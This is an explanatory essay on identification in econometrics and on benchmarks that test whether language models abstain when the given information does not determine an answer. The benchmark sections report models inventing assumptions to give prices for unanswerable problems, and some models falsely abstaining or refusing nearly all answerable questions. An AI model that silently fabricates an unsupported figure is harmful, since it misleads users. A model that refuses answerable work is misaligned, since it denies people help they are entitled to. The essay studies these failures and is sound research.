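# Can language models tell when the given information does not determine a quantity?

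## What it means for information to determine a quantity

Identification is the study of what the available information could reveal about a quantity. In econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, a quantity is identified when that information and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Many ordinary-looking requests for a number fail this condition, and better arithmetic does not help. The problem also arises for language models, because people often ask them for numbers and a model can produce a figure whether or not the information supports one.

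Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, earn a total of 90,000 a year. Their average income must be 45,000, but Ana could earn 60,000 and Ben 30,000, or the reverse, or they could earn the same, since all these splits give the same total. If neither income can be negative, we can conclude from the total only that Ana earns between 0 and 90,000.

### Definitions

Econometricians call two accounts of the world observationally equivalent when they imply the same observable information. The 60,000/30,000 split and the equal split are observationally equivalent to someone who sees only the total, because both add up to 90,000. A quantity is identified if exactly one value of it is compatible with the information and the assumptions. The average is identified, but Ana's income is not, because at least two values of it are compatible. The identified set contains all the compatible values, and its lower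 and upper ends are the bounds.

Ana's income is not identified, but the total narrows the possible values from any amount of zero or more to amounts from zero to 90,000. A quantity is partially identified when the information rules out some values but leaves more than one. Manski (2026) uses the term this way in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen terms for identification, differs slightly by counting a single remaining value as a special case of partial identification.

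A notation from Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, covers the example without any statistical model. Let U be the set of all states of the world that the assumptions allow. A function λ takes each state s to what the observer knows, and a function θ takes it to what the observer wants to learn. If the observer finds that λ(s) = ℓ, the identified set is

Θ(ℓ) = {θ(s) : s in U and λ(s) = ℓ},

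and θ is identified at ℓ when Θ(ℓ) has exactly one member. For the couple, a state is a pair of incomes (a, b) with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, the observer knows λ = a + b, and ℓ is 90,000. Taking θ = (a + b)/2 gives the single value 45,000. Taking θ = a gives the whole interval from 0 to 90,000.

The words "at ℓ" are needed because identification can depend on the observed value. If the total were zero, both incomes would have to be zero, so Ana's would be identified. Basse and Bojinov therefore distinguish identification at one observed value from identification everywhere, which requires a unique answer for every value that could be observed.

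An identified set can also have holes. If x² = 4, then x is either −2 or 2, and reporting only the bounds −2 and 2 would omit the fact that no value between them is possible. Bounds are sharp if the information and assumptions justify no narrower range. In Lewbel's example, if households spend an average share β of their budgets on food, the average share they spend on clothing lies between 0 and 1 − β. If β is 30 percent, the sharp bounds are 0 and 70 percent. Bounds of 0 and 100 percent would also be correct, but wider than necessary. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains the sharp identified set and possibly other values, and notes that an outer region is often much easier to find.

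Proving that a quantity is not identified can be quick, because it takes only two states that fit the given information but give the quantity different values. The two splits above are enough in the couple's case. Proving that a quantity is identified requires ruling out every such pair.

### What the assumptions contribute

The range for Ana's income depends on the assumption that incomes cannot be negative. If Ben runs a business that can lose money, Ana might earn 120,000 while Ben loses 30,000, and if his losses have no limit, her income has no upper bound. Other assumptions narrow the range, and one reduces it to a single value. The total is 90,000 in every row below.

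| Maintained assumptions | Identified set for Ana's income |
|---|---|
| None | Any amount |
| Neither income is negative | 0 to 90,000 |
| Neither income is negative, and Ana earns at least as much as Ben | 45,000 to 90,000 |
| Each earns at least 20,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Both earn the same | 45,000 |

Maintained assumptions are those an analyst takes as given without testing them. We cannot say whether Ana's income is identified until someone states these assumptions. Even a drug trial that assigns patients by coin flip needs them. Analysts usually measure the drug's effect by the difference in average outcomes between the two groups. Lewbel points out that this requires assuming, for instance, that patients do not drop out for reasons connected with their outcomes and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's health.

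Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Assuming equal pay gives the most precise answer in the table, but the total is no evidence for that assumption, because any total is compatible with an equal split. The total can refute some other assumptions. If an analyst assumes that each person earns at least 50,000, a total of 90,000 proves the assumption false, and the identified set is empty.

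When we test a language model with a question about Ana's income, the question has a provably right answer only if it specifies the assumptions. Otherwise, someone could defend the answer "45,000" by assuming equal pay, which the question doesn't rule out.

### Estimation error, confidence and ignorance

Non-identification is easy to confuse with other reasons for not having an answer. The most familiar is estimation error, which comes from having too little data. Suppose a survey asks couples only for their joint income. Surveying a million couples instead of a hundred makes the estimate of average joint income nearly exact, but leaves the average gap between the higher and the lower earner just as undetermined, because no report shows how the income is split.

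Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The first, where sampling error arises, goes from a finite sample to the probability distribution that generated it. The second goes from that distribution to the quantity of interest. To study the second step alone, Koopmans supposed that the analyst knew the distribution perfectly and asked what the analyst still could not determine. A quantity is not identified if even this knowledge does not determine it. As Lewbel notes, it follows that no estimation method can be relied on to converge to the quantity's true value as data accumulate. Manski gives survey non-response as an example of great practical importance. A larger sample contains more missing answers as well as more answers, so the analyst needs better data rather than more of the same kind. Conversely, an identified quantity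 can be estimated very badly from only ten observations.

Confidence is a belief about being right, and it can be low when the information determines a quantity or high when it does not. A nervous student may doubt that the couple's average is 45,000, although no other value is possible. Someone who knows many similar couples may put a 70 percent chance on Ana being the higher earner, and may be right in 70 percent of such cases. That belief is reasonable, but it relies on experience of other couples, and the total still fits every split. In *SILICA*, a test built on invented languages, Xu and Guan (2026) describe a prompt whose clues fit two dictionaries, one in which an unknown word means "see" and another in which it means "help". A translation offered with low confidence is still an arbitrary choice between the two. According to Xu and Guan, the correct output is to state that the evidence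 does not settle the meaning.

Non-identification also differs from ignorance of a fact. A person who has never looked up the height of a mountain does not know it, but the question has one answer, which a reference book contains. Ana's income is also a fact, and a payslip would show it, but the payslip would add new information to the problem. Identification concerns the problem as given, and even perfect reasoning from the total alone would not recover the split. Tests of whether models decline to answer often mix these cases. Xu and Guan note that one of them, AbstentionBench, spans twenty datasets that include unknown answers, underspecified questions, false premises and outdated information. A good overall score on such a collection may be weak evidence that a model recognizes non-identification in particular.

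### From supply and demand to bounds

The textbook identification problem in economics is to recover supply and demand curves from observed prices and quantities. Each observation is a point where a supply curve and a demand curve cross, so the observations together may not trace out either curve. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with first recognising the problem, in 1915. In Wright's example, an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Wright's 1928 book contains what may be the earliest solution, which is to use an instrument. In the simplest modern setting, an instrument is a variable that shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment.

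The pig iron case also shows that the word "identified" is ambiguous. The data completely determine the line fitted to prices and quantities, so the line is unique, but it may not be the curve the economist wanted. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* distinguishes being unique from corresponding to the desired entity, and from fitting a theory's interpretation of it. The formal theory deals with uniqueness, so an identified number can still measure the wrong thing.

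Koopmans, who gave identifiability its name, explained the supply-and-demand problem with a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. The prankster then adds two fifths of the true demand equation to three fifths of the true supply equation and presents that as the supply equation. Suppose a price rise of one unit actually cuts demand by 2 units and raises supply by 2. The false equations then show demand falling by two thirds of a unit and supply rising by two fifths. Both slopes have the expected signs, and the false equations fit every observation as well as the true ones, because anything that satisfies two equations also satisfies their weighted sum. No amount of data can therefore show which pair is true.

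Koopmans then let rainfall affect the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any equation that mixes some of the supply equation into the demand equation then contains rainfall, so it cannot be the true demand equation. The demand curve is therefore identified, provided that rain does affect supply, but the supply curve is still not identified. In larger systems of equations, rank conditions replace inspection as the test for identification. Koopmans also showed that part of an equation can be identified when the rest is not. In one example, the data determine the relative importance of this year's and last year's income for demand but give no information about how demand responds to price.

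According to Manski, for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter and adopted whatever assumptions were needed to achieve it. Work on what can be learned about a quantity that is not identified was scattered. In 1934 Ragnar Frisch derived bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable contains measurement error. In 1951 Maurice Fréchet studied what the separate distributions of two variables imply about their joint distribution, which is a more general version of the couple's problem. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful.

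Systematic study began around 1990, much of it with Manski's papers. Researchers usually ask first what can be learned from the data under weak assumptions that most people would accept, often in the form of worst-case bounds, and then what each stronger assumption adds. The name "partial identification" became common in the early 2000s. The field is now a mainstream part of econometrics, though Manski still places it at the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science. He adds that many researchers still think only point-identified quantities are worth studying. Lewbel says uptake in applied work has been slow partly because the methods for estimating identified sets are complicated.

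### Language models and the two abstention errors

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this process "chain of thought". Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks.

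When a quantity is not identified, the right reply is to abstain, which means declining to give a value because the information does not determine one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark of causal questions about data, names the two possible errors. A missed abstention is a value given for a quantity that is not identified, such as "Ana earns 45,000". A false abstention is a refusal to give a value for a quantity that is identified, such as "the average cannot be determined". If the question is about Ana's income, the reply "between 0 and 90,000" is neither error, and it is more useful than a bare refusal.

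A single error rate does not separate missed abstentions, where the model answers when it should abstain, from false ones, where it abstains when it should answer. Leban and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on two exams and looked at the tasks where either the correct reply or the model's own reply was to abstain. On the exam modelled on real-world datasets, 21.8 percent of these tasks were missed abstentions and 5.7 percent were false ones. On the harder exam, the figures were 10.5 and 16.8 percent. The totals are almost the same, 27.5 and 27.3 percent, even though the errors were mostly missed abstentions on the first exam and false ones on the second.

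A model that always abstains never commits a missed abstention, but it is useless, so a sound benchmark must not reward it. If 90 of 100 questions concern non-identified quantities, constant refusal is right 90 percent of the time. A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of identified questions that the model answers and the share of non-identified questions on which it abstains. Constant refusal and constant answering both score 50 percent on this measure. Xu and Guan tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, without a reasoning trace. It abstained on 97.5 percent of the non-identified questions but attempted only 3 percent of the identified ones, so its balanced accuracy was just above 50 percent.

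Balancing answerable and unanswerable questions only partly solves the problem. If a benchmark also requires the value to be correct, a model that answers every question and gets the value right on half of the answerable ones drops to 25 percent, while one that refuses every question still scores 50. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) paired answerable questions with unanswerable twins and compared a new search method with eleven existing ones. On two of the question sets, nine of the eleven existing methods scored lower than a program that refused every question would have.

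Xu and Guan use a stricter rule. They ask two questions about the same information, which determines the answer to only one of them, much as one might ask for both the couple's average and Ana's income. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores zero. A model that ignores the information and answers a random share α of all questions makes both decisions correctly with probability α(1 − α), which is at most 1/4.

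## Rank conditions and word problems with missing facts

Suppose two apples and three pears cost 12, and four apples and six pears cost 24. If a is the price of an apple and p the price of a pear, these facts become two equations:

2a + 3p = 12

4a + 6p = 24

The second equation is the first one doubled, so it adds no information, and neither price can be determined even though two equations are normally enough to find two unknowns. For example, apples at 3 and pears at 2 fit both facts, and so do apples at 1.50 and pears at 3.

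If prices cannot be negative, the identified sets are 0 to 6 for the price of an apple and 0 to 4 for the price of a pear. An apple costs 6 only if pears are free. The two prices still constrain each other, because a = 6 − 1.5p. An apple therefore cannot cost 6 while a pear costs 4.

Some totals are determined even when the individual prices are not. If two apples and three pears cost 12, then six apples and nine pears cost 36, because 6a + 9p is three times 2a + 3p.

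### The row-space test

The same reasoning works for any set of linear equations. We can write the equations as Ax = b, where x lists the unknowns, each row of the table A holds the coefficients of one equation, and b lists the totals. We want a combination of the unknowns, c·x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, such as the price of one apple, where c = (1, 0), or the cost of six apples and nine pears, where c = (6, 9). The row space of A is the set of all rows we can build by multiplying the rows of A by numbers and adding the results. If the equations have a solution and the unknowns can take any real value, then c·x is identified exactly when c lies in the row space of A.

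For the first half of the proof, suppose that c is a linear combination of the rows of A. The same combination of the entries of b then gives the value of c·x, so c·x is the same for every solution. For the second half, suppose that c is not in the row space. Then there is a direction n in which we can move the unknowns so that every equation still holds but c·x changes. The starting point and the end point are observationally equivalent, so c·x is not identified. In the fruit example, n = (3, −2). Raising the apple price by 3 and cutting the pear price by 2 changes the price of an apple but leaves both totals and 6a + 9p the same.

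The rank of A is its number of independent rows, which is 1 for the fruit equations. To apply the test, we add c to A as an extra row and compute the rank again. Adding (6, 9) leaves the rank at 1, so that total is identified, but adding (1, 0) raises it to 2, so the apple price is not identified. Identifying every unknown requires a rank equal to the number of unknowns. If a set of equations has a solution, the number of equations minus the rank is the number of redundant equations. *Solutions for Underdetermined Generalized Absolute Value Equations* (2024) notes that we can drop these without changing the solutions.

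Equations can also contradict each other. If the second fact had been that four apples and six pears cost 25, no prices would fit both facts. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the standard check, which compares the rank of A with its rank after adding b as an extra column. If adding b raises the rank, there is no solution. Otherwise there is at least one.

The row-space test does not account for other restrictions on the unknowns, which can determine a quantity that the equations alone leave open. Suppose the shop charges a positive whole number for each fruit. Since 3p = 12 − 2a is even, p must be even. A pear price of 4 would make apples free, so pears cost 2 and apples cost 3. Both prices are identified, although the rank is still 1. A word problem about prices should therefore state whether fractional prices are allowed.

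### Order and rank in supply and demand

The test also applies to supply and demand. In Koopmans's example rainfall shifted supply, and here income shifts demand. Let q be the quantity sold, p the price of a single good, and y the buyers' income:

Demand: q = αp + βy + u

Supply: q = γp + v

The terms u and v stand for everything else that shifts demand and supply. Income is exogenous, which here means unrelated to u and v. Suppose that in the data, when income rises by one unit, price rises by 2 and quantity by 1 on average. Income does not appear in the supply equation, so this change is a movement along the supply curve, and γ = 1/2.

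For the demand curve, the same change gives 1 = 2α + β, which is one equation with two unknowns. A demand slope of α = −1 with an income effect of β = 3 satisfies it, and so does α = −2 with β = 5. More data would not help us choose between these pairs, because each fits the same data with a different u. It equals q + p − 3y under the first pair and q + 2p − 5y under the second, and both are unrelated to income.

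If we list the unknowns as (α, β, γ), the data give the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The row for γ alone, (0, 0, 1), is in their row space, so γ is identified. The rows for α alone and β alone are not, so neither is identified, but 2α + β is, just as the cost of six apples and nine pears was. Under the weak assumption that buyers do not buy more when the price rises, α is at most zero, so β is at least 1.

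Under the stronger assumption that u and v are uncorrelated, all the coefficients are identified. Lewbel mentions such restrictions on how the error terms vary together as another source of identification. Once γ is known, we can compute v as q − p/2. Because v shifts the price and is uncorrelated with u, it can serve as an instrument for price in the demand equation, which identifies α and then β.

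The order condition screens for such failures with a quick count. Lewbel's general form requires as many equations as unknowns. For one equation in a market system, the usual version requires the equation to leave out at least as many exogenous variables as it has jointly determined variables on its right-hand side. The supply equation has one jointly determined variable on its right-hand side, price, and leaves out one exogenous variable, income, so it passes. The demand equation also contains price but leaves out no exogenous variables, so it fails.

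A supply curve can pass the order condition and still not be identified. Suppose β = 0, so income has no effect on demand. The supply equation still leaves out income, so the count is unchanged and the curve still passes. But income now moves neither price nor quantity, and the equation for γ becomes 0 = 0 × γ, which every value of γ satisfies. The supply curve therefore fails the rank condition, which requires the omitted variable to shift the other curve.

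Such failures require a coincidence, and Lewbel notes that in many applications the order condition may be enough for generic identification, meaning identification at almost all parameter values. In practice, a β close to zero also causes problems. The rank condition then holds, but we must compute γ as the ratio of two tiny effects, and a small sampling error can change the result greatly.

Counting can also wrongly imply that a curve is not identified. In an example that Lewbel calls surprising, the demand curve is straight, the supply curve is quadratic, and income still appears only in demand. There seem to be too few outside variables to identify either curve, yet both are identified. The reason for demand is easier to see by starting with the case where both curves are straight. At an income of y, average price is 2y and average quantity is y (leaving out constants), so y = 2αy + βy.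 Dividing by y gives 2α + β = 1 at every income level, so each new level repeats the same equation, like the second fact about the fruit.

With a curved supply, price and quantity no longer rise in proportion to income. Suppose the average price is 2 and the average quantity is 1 when income is one unit, and both averages are 3 when income is two. The demand equation then gives 2α + β = 1 and 3α + 2β = 3. These equations are independent, and their only solution is α = −1 and β = 3. Lewbel points out that the method would fail if income took only the values zero and one, because there would be no second equation. The method also relies on the demand curve being exactly straight, and Lewbel recommends using this kind of identification alongside outside instruments where they exist.

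### Deleting a fact from a word problem

Most school word problems are small systems of linear equations, so it is easy to prove that the answer is no longer determined when a necessary fact is deleted. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates such problems from a tree. One fact gives the price of the first item on a menu, and each further fact links a new item to one already in the tree. In one example, a burger costs 14, three scrambled eggs cost 4 less than two burgers, three pies cost 12 less than three burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs 13 less than three scrambled eggs. The solver can work out that a scrambled egg costs 8 and then that the sandwich costs 11.

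To make the problem unanswerable, the program deletes a fact on the path from the known price to the item in question, such as the one linking eggs to burgers. A sandwich then costs 8 if an egg costs 7, and 11 if an egg costs 8. The program draws only whole-number prices between 5 and 15, but even a solver who knew this would have four possible prices for the sandwich. The price of a pie can still be determined, because it depends only on the price of a burger.

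Ouyang gave several models 100 problems of each kind at each depth, where depth is the number of facts in the chain leading to the price. Ouyang instructed the models to indicate when a problem lacked the conditions needed to answer it. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini.

| Depth | GPT-4o: answerable problems solved | GPT-4o: unanswerable problems recognised | o3-mini: answerable problems solved | o3-mini: unanswerable problems recognised |
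|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 100% | 82% |
| 8 | 84% | 39% | 100% | 77% |

At depth 8, GPT-4o solved 84 percent of the answerable problems but recognised only 39 percent of the unanswerable ones. It called just 2 percent of the answerable problems unanswerable. The results show that a model can be good at solving problems but poor at noticing when a fact is missing. In this test, o3-mini solved every answerable problem, yet it supplied a price for 42 percent of the unanswerable ones at depth 2, where each problem mentions only four items. Ouyang found that it tended to invent an assumption to fill the gap. These results are from early 2025, and both models are now old.

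The errors also varied with features that don't affect whether the price can be determined. GPT-4o failed to abstain more often when the items had longer names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice", and when the menu had extra branches. At depth 8, it gave a price more than 60 percent of the time if the deleted fact was three to six steps from the item asked about, but less than half the time if it was one, two or seven steps away.

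Comparing the number of facts with the number of items classifies every problem in TreeCut correctly, because a complete tree contains exactly one fact per item and the deletion removes one. Ouyang's own example answer uses such a count: "2 variables but only 1 linear formula". GPT-4o therefore failed on problems that the order condition alone classifies correctly.

### Which fact would settle the answer

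Someone who notices that the apple price is not identified can ask for another fact, but not every fact would help. The price of a pear would settle it, and so would the combined cost of one apple and one pear. The cost of eight apples and twelve pears would not, because the given facts already imply it. In general, a new equation is useful only if adding it brings the desired combination into the row space.

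*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose a useful question. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model must pick, from a list, the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. The useful question is how many she had at the start. The benchmark includes school mathematics in words and in equations, logic puzzles about the properties of an imaginary person, and planning problems about stacking blocks.

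Li and colleagues tested models between June 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98 percent of the school problems written as equations and 91 percent of those written in words, but on only 50 percent of the logic puzzles and 42 percent of the planning problems. A simple search program that looked ten steps ahead scored 99.8 percent on the logic puzzles and 94 percent on the planning problems, so mechanical search was usually enough to find the useful question. Li and colleagues suspect that the school problems are easier because they are smaller, with 3.5 variables on average against about 38 in a logic puzzle. The developers may also have tuned their models for school mathematics.

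Models might struggle with reasoning in general rather than with spotting the missing fact. To check, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once they restored a missing fact. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this filter on all 1,150 logic puzzles but chose the right question for only 37 percent of them. The filter was lenient, however, because the answers to the puzzles are true or false and a model needed to get only one of possibly several completed versions right, which it could often do by guessing.

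In another experiment, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and allowed the reply "not sure". That was the right reply for 41.8 percent of the planning problems, but without worked examples or written reasoning steps, GPT-4o gave it for only 0.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6 percent. For the school equations, the models were scored on detecting incomplete problems, and they lost points both for missing an incomplete problem and for replying "not sure" to a complete one. Asking for written steps raised GPT-4o's score from 30 to 84 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65 to 97, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's fell from 22 to 12.

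Noticing that something is missing was only weakly related to knowing what it is. Across models and problems, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and just under 0.3 for the school problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall together.

### When several facts are missing

The 2026 studies test newer models. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the QuestBench approach to problems that lack up to four facts. Its main models include GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and several open models. Its 5,251 problems cover mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and a guessing game. The paper defines the degree of underspecification, k, as the smallest number of additional variables whose values would always be enough to determine the answer.

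Huang and colleagues first gave models logic problems that each lacked at least one fact and asked how many facts were missing. The options were zero to four and "not sure." The models chose zero for only 0.6 percent of the problems. This is far better than the earlier results, but the question itself suggests that something may be missing. Because none of the problems were complete, the test also can't measure how often models wrongly abstain on complete problems.

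The models did much worse at judging how many facts were missing. Accuracy fell below one half when two or more were missing. When two were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to name the missing facts, no model picked exactly the right set for more than 40 percent of the problems with two missing or 20 percent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. Huang and colleagues scored replies against one designated set of facts even if another set of the same size would also have sufficed, but they report that their conclusions do not depend on which set they designated. General weakness at logic cannot explain the results, because the models answered correctly once they had all the missing values.

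In the main experiment, the models asked for one fact at a time and decided when to stop. They often stopped before they had enough facts to determine the answer. A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. On problems with at least two missing facts, 12 of 14 models recovered to within 5 percentage points of the success rate they reached after a good first question. As k grew, it mattered more whether a model kept asking. The reasoning traces also matched Li and colleagues' finding that models can notice that information is missing without naming what is missing. Models that mentioned the relevant missing facts in their first trace were more likely to gather enough information, but a general remark that more information was needed barely predicted whether they would.

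The number of questions needed can depend on the answers, much as identification can depend on the observed value. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills identifies the animal if the answer is yes, but leaves three possibilities if the answer is no.

Scoring only the final answer can hide whether a model had enough facts to determine it. Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters multiple-choice medical questions with most of the patient's details removed and required it to choose an answer. It answered 58 to 69 percent correctly, compared with 86 to 91 percent with the full details. The researchers therefore record whether the gathered facts determine the answer separately from whether the answer is right. In their own tests, they also run each problem once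 for every answer that fits the initial facts, so that a model cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely answer.

School mathematics no longer separates good models from bad ones in this setting. Huang and colleagues found that current models reliably solved the school equations even with several values removed, so they had to build a harder version with longer chains of dependence.

### Permission to call a problem unsolvable

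Users usually ask a model to solve a problem and rarely ask how many facts are missing. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compared two prompts in English, French and Greek. One told the model to solve the problem step by step, and the other also allowed it to state that the problem was unsolvable. The problems came from ReliableMath, an English benchmark that the researchers translated into French and Greek. It has 313 solvable problems, from school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants.

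Under the first prompt, two Qwen3 models abstained on about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and the other models, including Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, did so less often. Under the second prompt, abstention rose sharply for every model, which also led to false abstentions on solvable problems. The Gemma and Qwen3 models recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they made more false abstentions in French than in English, and more still in Greek. Two Llama models adapted to French and Greek each abstained most in the language they were adapted to, on solvable and unsolvable problems alike, so the adaptation seems to have made them more likely to abstain but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

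Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a problem was solvable. They treated the probe's prediction as the model's own assessment and measured how often the model's written verdict agreed with it. On unsolvable problems in English, agreement rose from 27 to 76 percent for Gemma 4 when the prompt allowed the verdict "unsolvable", and from 51 to 80 percent for the larger Qwen3 model. This suggests that some information about solvability is present in the activations even when the model writes out a solution. However, the rise is not independent evidence, because if the probe labels most of the unsolvable problems correctly, agreement will rise whenever a model writes "unsolvable" more often.

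Like AbstentionBench, the unsolvable set mixes different cases. Some variants omit essential information, so several answers remain possible, while others contradict it, so no answer fits. A solver can notice a contradiction during an ordinary calculation, when two results disagree, but can miss an omission by silently assuming a value and finishing without any conflict.

Prompt wording probably explains much of the spread between the 2026 results. Models almost never treated an incomplete problem as complete when asked how many facts it lacked, but they usually failed to abstain when asked only for a solution. Permission to abstain does not fully prevent this failure. GPT-4o had permission in TreeCut and still gave a price for most of the deepest unanswerable problems. Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates may be better.

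*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 274 problems with missing premises and sorts replies into five kinds. For the apple price, a silent hallucination would be "3", and an explicit assumption would be "2.40, if apples and pears cost the same". The other three kinds are abstaining, asking for the price of a pear, and giving the conditional answer a = 6 − 1.5p. The benchmark favours asking and conditional answers over a generic refusal. The conditional answer is particularly informative here because it contains all the information in the equations about the two prices.

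### Problems where counting gives the wrong verdict

A model could do well on TreeCut by counting facts and items, without recognizing whether the facts are independent. To distinguish these abilities, a test needs problems where counting equations and checking their rank lead to different answers. The fruit example provides such problems. In every row below, the first equation is 2a + 3p = 12, prices may be fractions, and neither price is negative. The counting rule is to answer only if there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

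| Second equation | Quantity wanted | Correct reply | Verdict from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a + 6p = 24 | Price of an apple | Not identified, 0 to 6 | Answer (wrong) |
| 4a + 5p = 22 | Price of an apple | 3 | Answer (right) |
| None | Price of an apple | Not identified, 0 to 6 | Abstain (right) |
| None | Six apples and nine pears | 36 | Abstain (wrong) |

Redundancy can be harder to spot than a doubled equation. Suppose an apple and a pear cost 5 together, a pear and a melon cost 6 together, and a melon costs 1 more than an apple. There are three facts and three unknowns, but subtracting the first fact from the second gives the third. Prices of 3, 2 and 4 for the apple, pear and melon fit all three facts, and so do prices of 2, 3 and 3.

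No published test of language models appears to use problems like the first row, which have at least as many equations as unknowns but too few independent equations. *MIRA-Math* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent must request information from another, has a family of problems called "rank-deficient linear system". The first agent has two equations in three unknowns, and the second has two more, either of which would complete the system. But the first agent's two equations are independent, so counting equations and unknowns is enough to show that information is missing. The fourth row has a rough counterpart in QuestBench, where some planning problems leave the starting position partly unknown but have the same shortest plan in every case.

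Whether those problems have a unique answer can also depend on the range of allowed values. At the easiest level, the solutions are whole numbers from −6 to 6. The equations x + 2y + 3z = 6 and 4x − y + 2z = 5, which have coefficients of the permitted size, have infinitely many real solutions, but x = y = z = 1 is the only solution in whole numbers within that range. A solver who knew the range could therefore find the answer to this supposedly incomplete problem.

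The closest familiar form is the data-sufficiency question in the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. The candidate is given two statements and must decide whether the question can be answered from the first alone, the second alone, both together, each separately, or not even both. In the fruit problem, the question would be the price of an apple, and the statements would be the two original equations. The correct choice is that even both together are not enough, but a candidate who counts equations will choose "both together".

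Ashrafimoghari, Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the GMAT*, gave seven models three official practice exams. Data sufficiency was the weakest of the five question types for every model. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, got 61 percent right (25 of 41), compared with 85 percent (44 of 52) on ordinary problem solving. These samples are small, and the models date from 2023. The lower score also does not show that dependent statements caused the difficulty, because Ashrafimoghari and colleagues sorted the errors by mathematical topic, such as geometry or exponents, and not by whether one statement repeated the other.

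Outside word problems, one benchmark contains a case where the rank stays too low despite plentiful data. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) combines a language-model agent, which proposes equations for physical systems, with an ordinary program that checks the rank. The researchers ran the program on 122 systems that a rival agent, LLM-ACES, uses as its benchmark. For one system with three unknown constants, the rank was only 2 even with the best additional experiment available. Two different sets of values for the constants gave results that agreed to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ from every available starting point, so no experiment available to the agent could distinguish them. It is unknown whether the agent gets stuck on this system, because LLM-ACES reports one run per system and publishes only aggregate results.

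## Tests in which non-identification can be proved

TreeCut makes a question unanswerable by removing a link from a chain of prices, so its proof works only for problems built as chains. A more general method works for any problem with a finite number of possibilities. The designer lists every hypothesis that could be true, discards the ones that conflict with the evidence, and checks whether the rest all give the same answer. If they do, the answer is identified, while any two that give different answers prove that it is not.

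Suppose an apple and a pear cost 5 together, and each price is a whole number from 1 to 9. Of the 81 possible pairs of prices, four add up to 5: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Two apples and two pears cost 10 under all four pairs, so that cost is identified. The price of an apple is not identified, because it is 1 under the first pair and 2 under the second. Anyone can check this by confirming that both pairs add up to 5, without trusting the answer key.

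### Definitions and an impossibility argument

Xu and Guan built SILICA on this method. Each hypothesis h is a complete invented language, with a dictionary and a grammar, and each problem declares a finite set H of such languages. The version space V(E) contains the languages in H that fit the evidence E. If f(h, q) is the answer to question q when h is the true language, the set of possible answers is

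A(q, E) = {f(h, q) : h in V(E)}.

This is the identified set again, with H as the set of states that the assumptions allow, so a model should answer only if A(q, E) has exactly one member.

When A(q, E) contains two different answers, a and b, no solver can be sure of answering correctly. Some language in V(E) gives the answer a, and another gives b. The solver is given the same H, E and q whichever language is true, so even if it guesses at random, its probability of answering a is the same in both cases. To be sure of answering correctly, it would need to answer a with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The argument is relative to H, because adding languages to H can make an identified answer unidentified, just as Ana's income lost its upper bound once we allowed Ben to make losses.

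In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described the rule of answering only where all the hypotheses that fit the data agree, which they called the "consistent selective strategy". But the rule can abstain often. *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (2018) uses it inside a search procedure whose performance guarantees depend on showing that the rule does not abstain on too many examples.

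Proving that an answer is identified usually takes longer than proving that it is not, because it requires checking every possibility that fits the given information. Linear equations are an exception, because the combination of equations that yields the answer is a short proof. Alpay and Alakkad (2026) use such proofs to test language models in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*.

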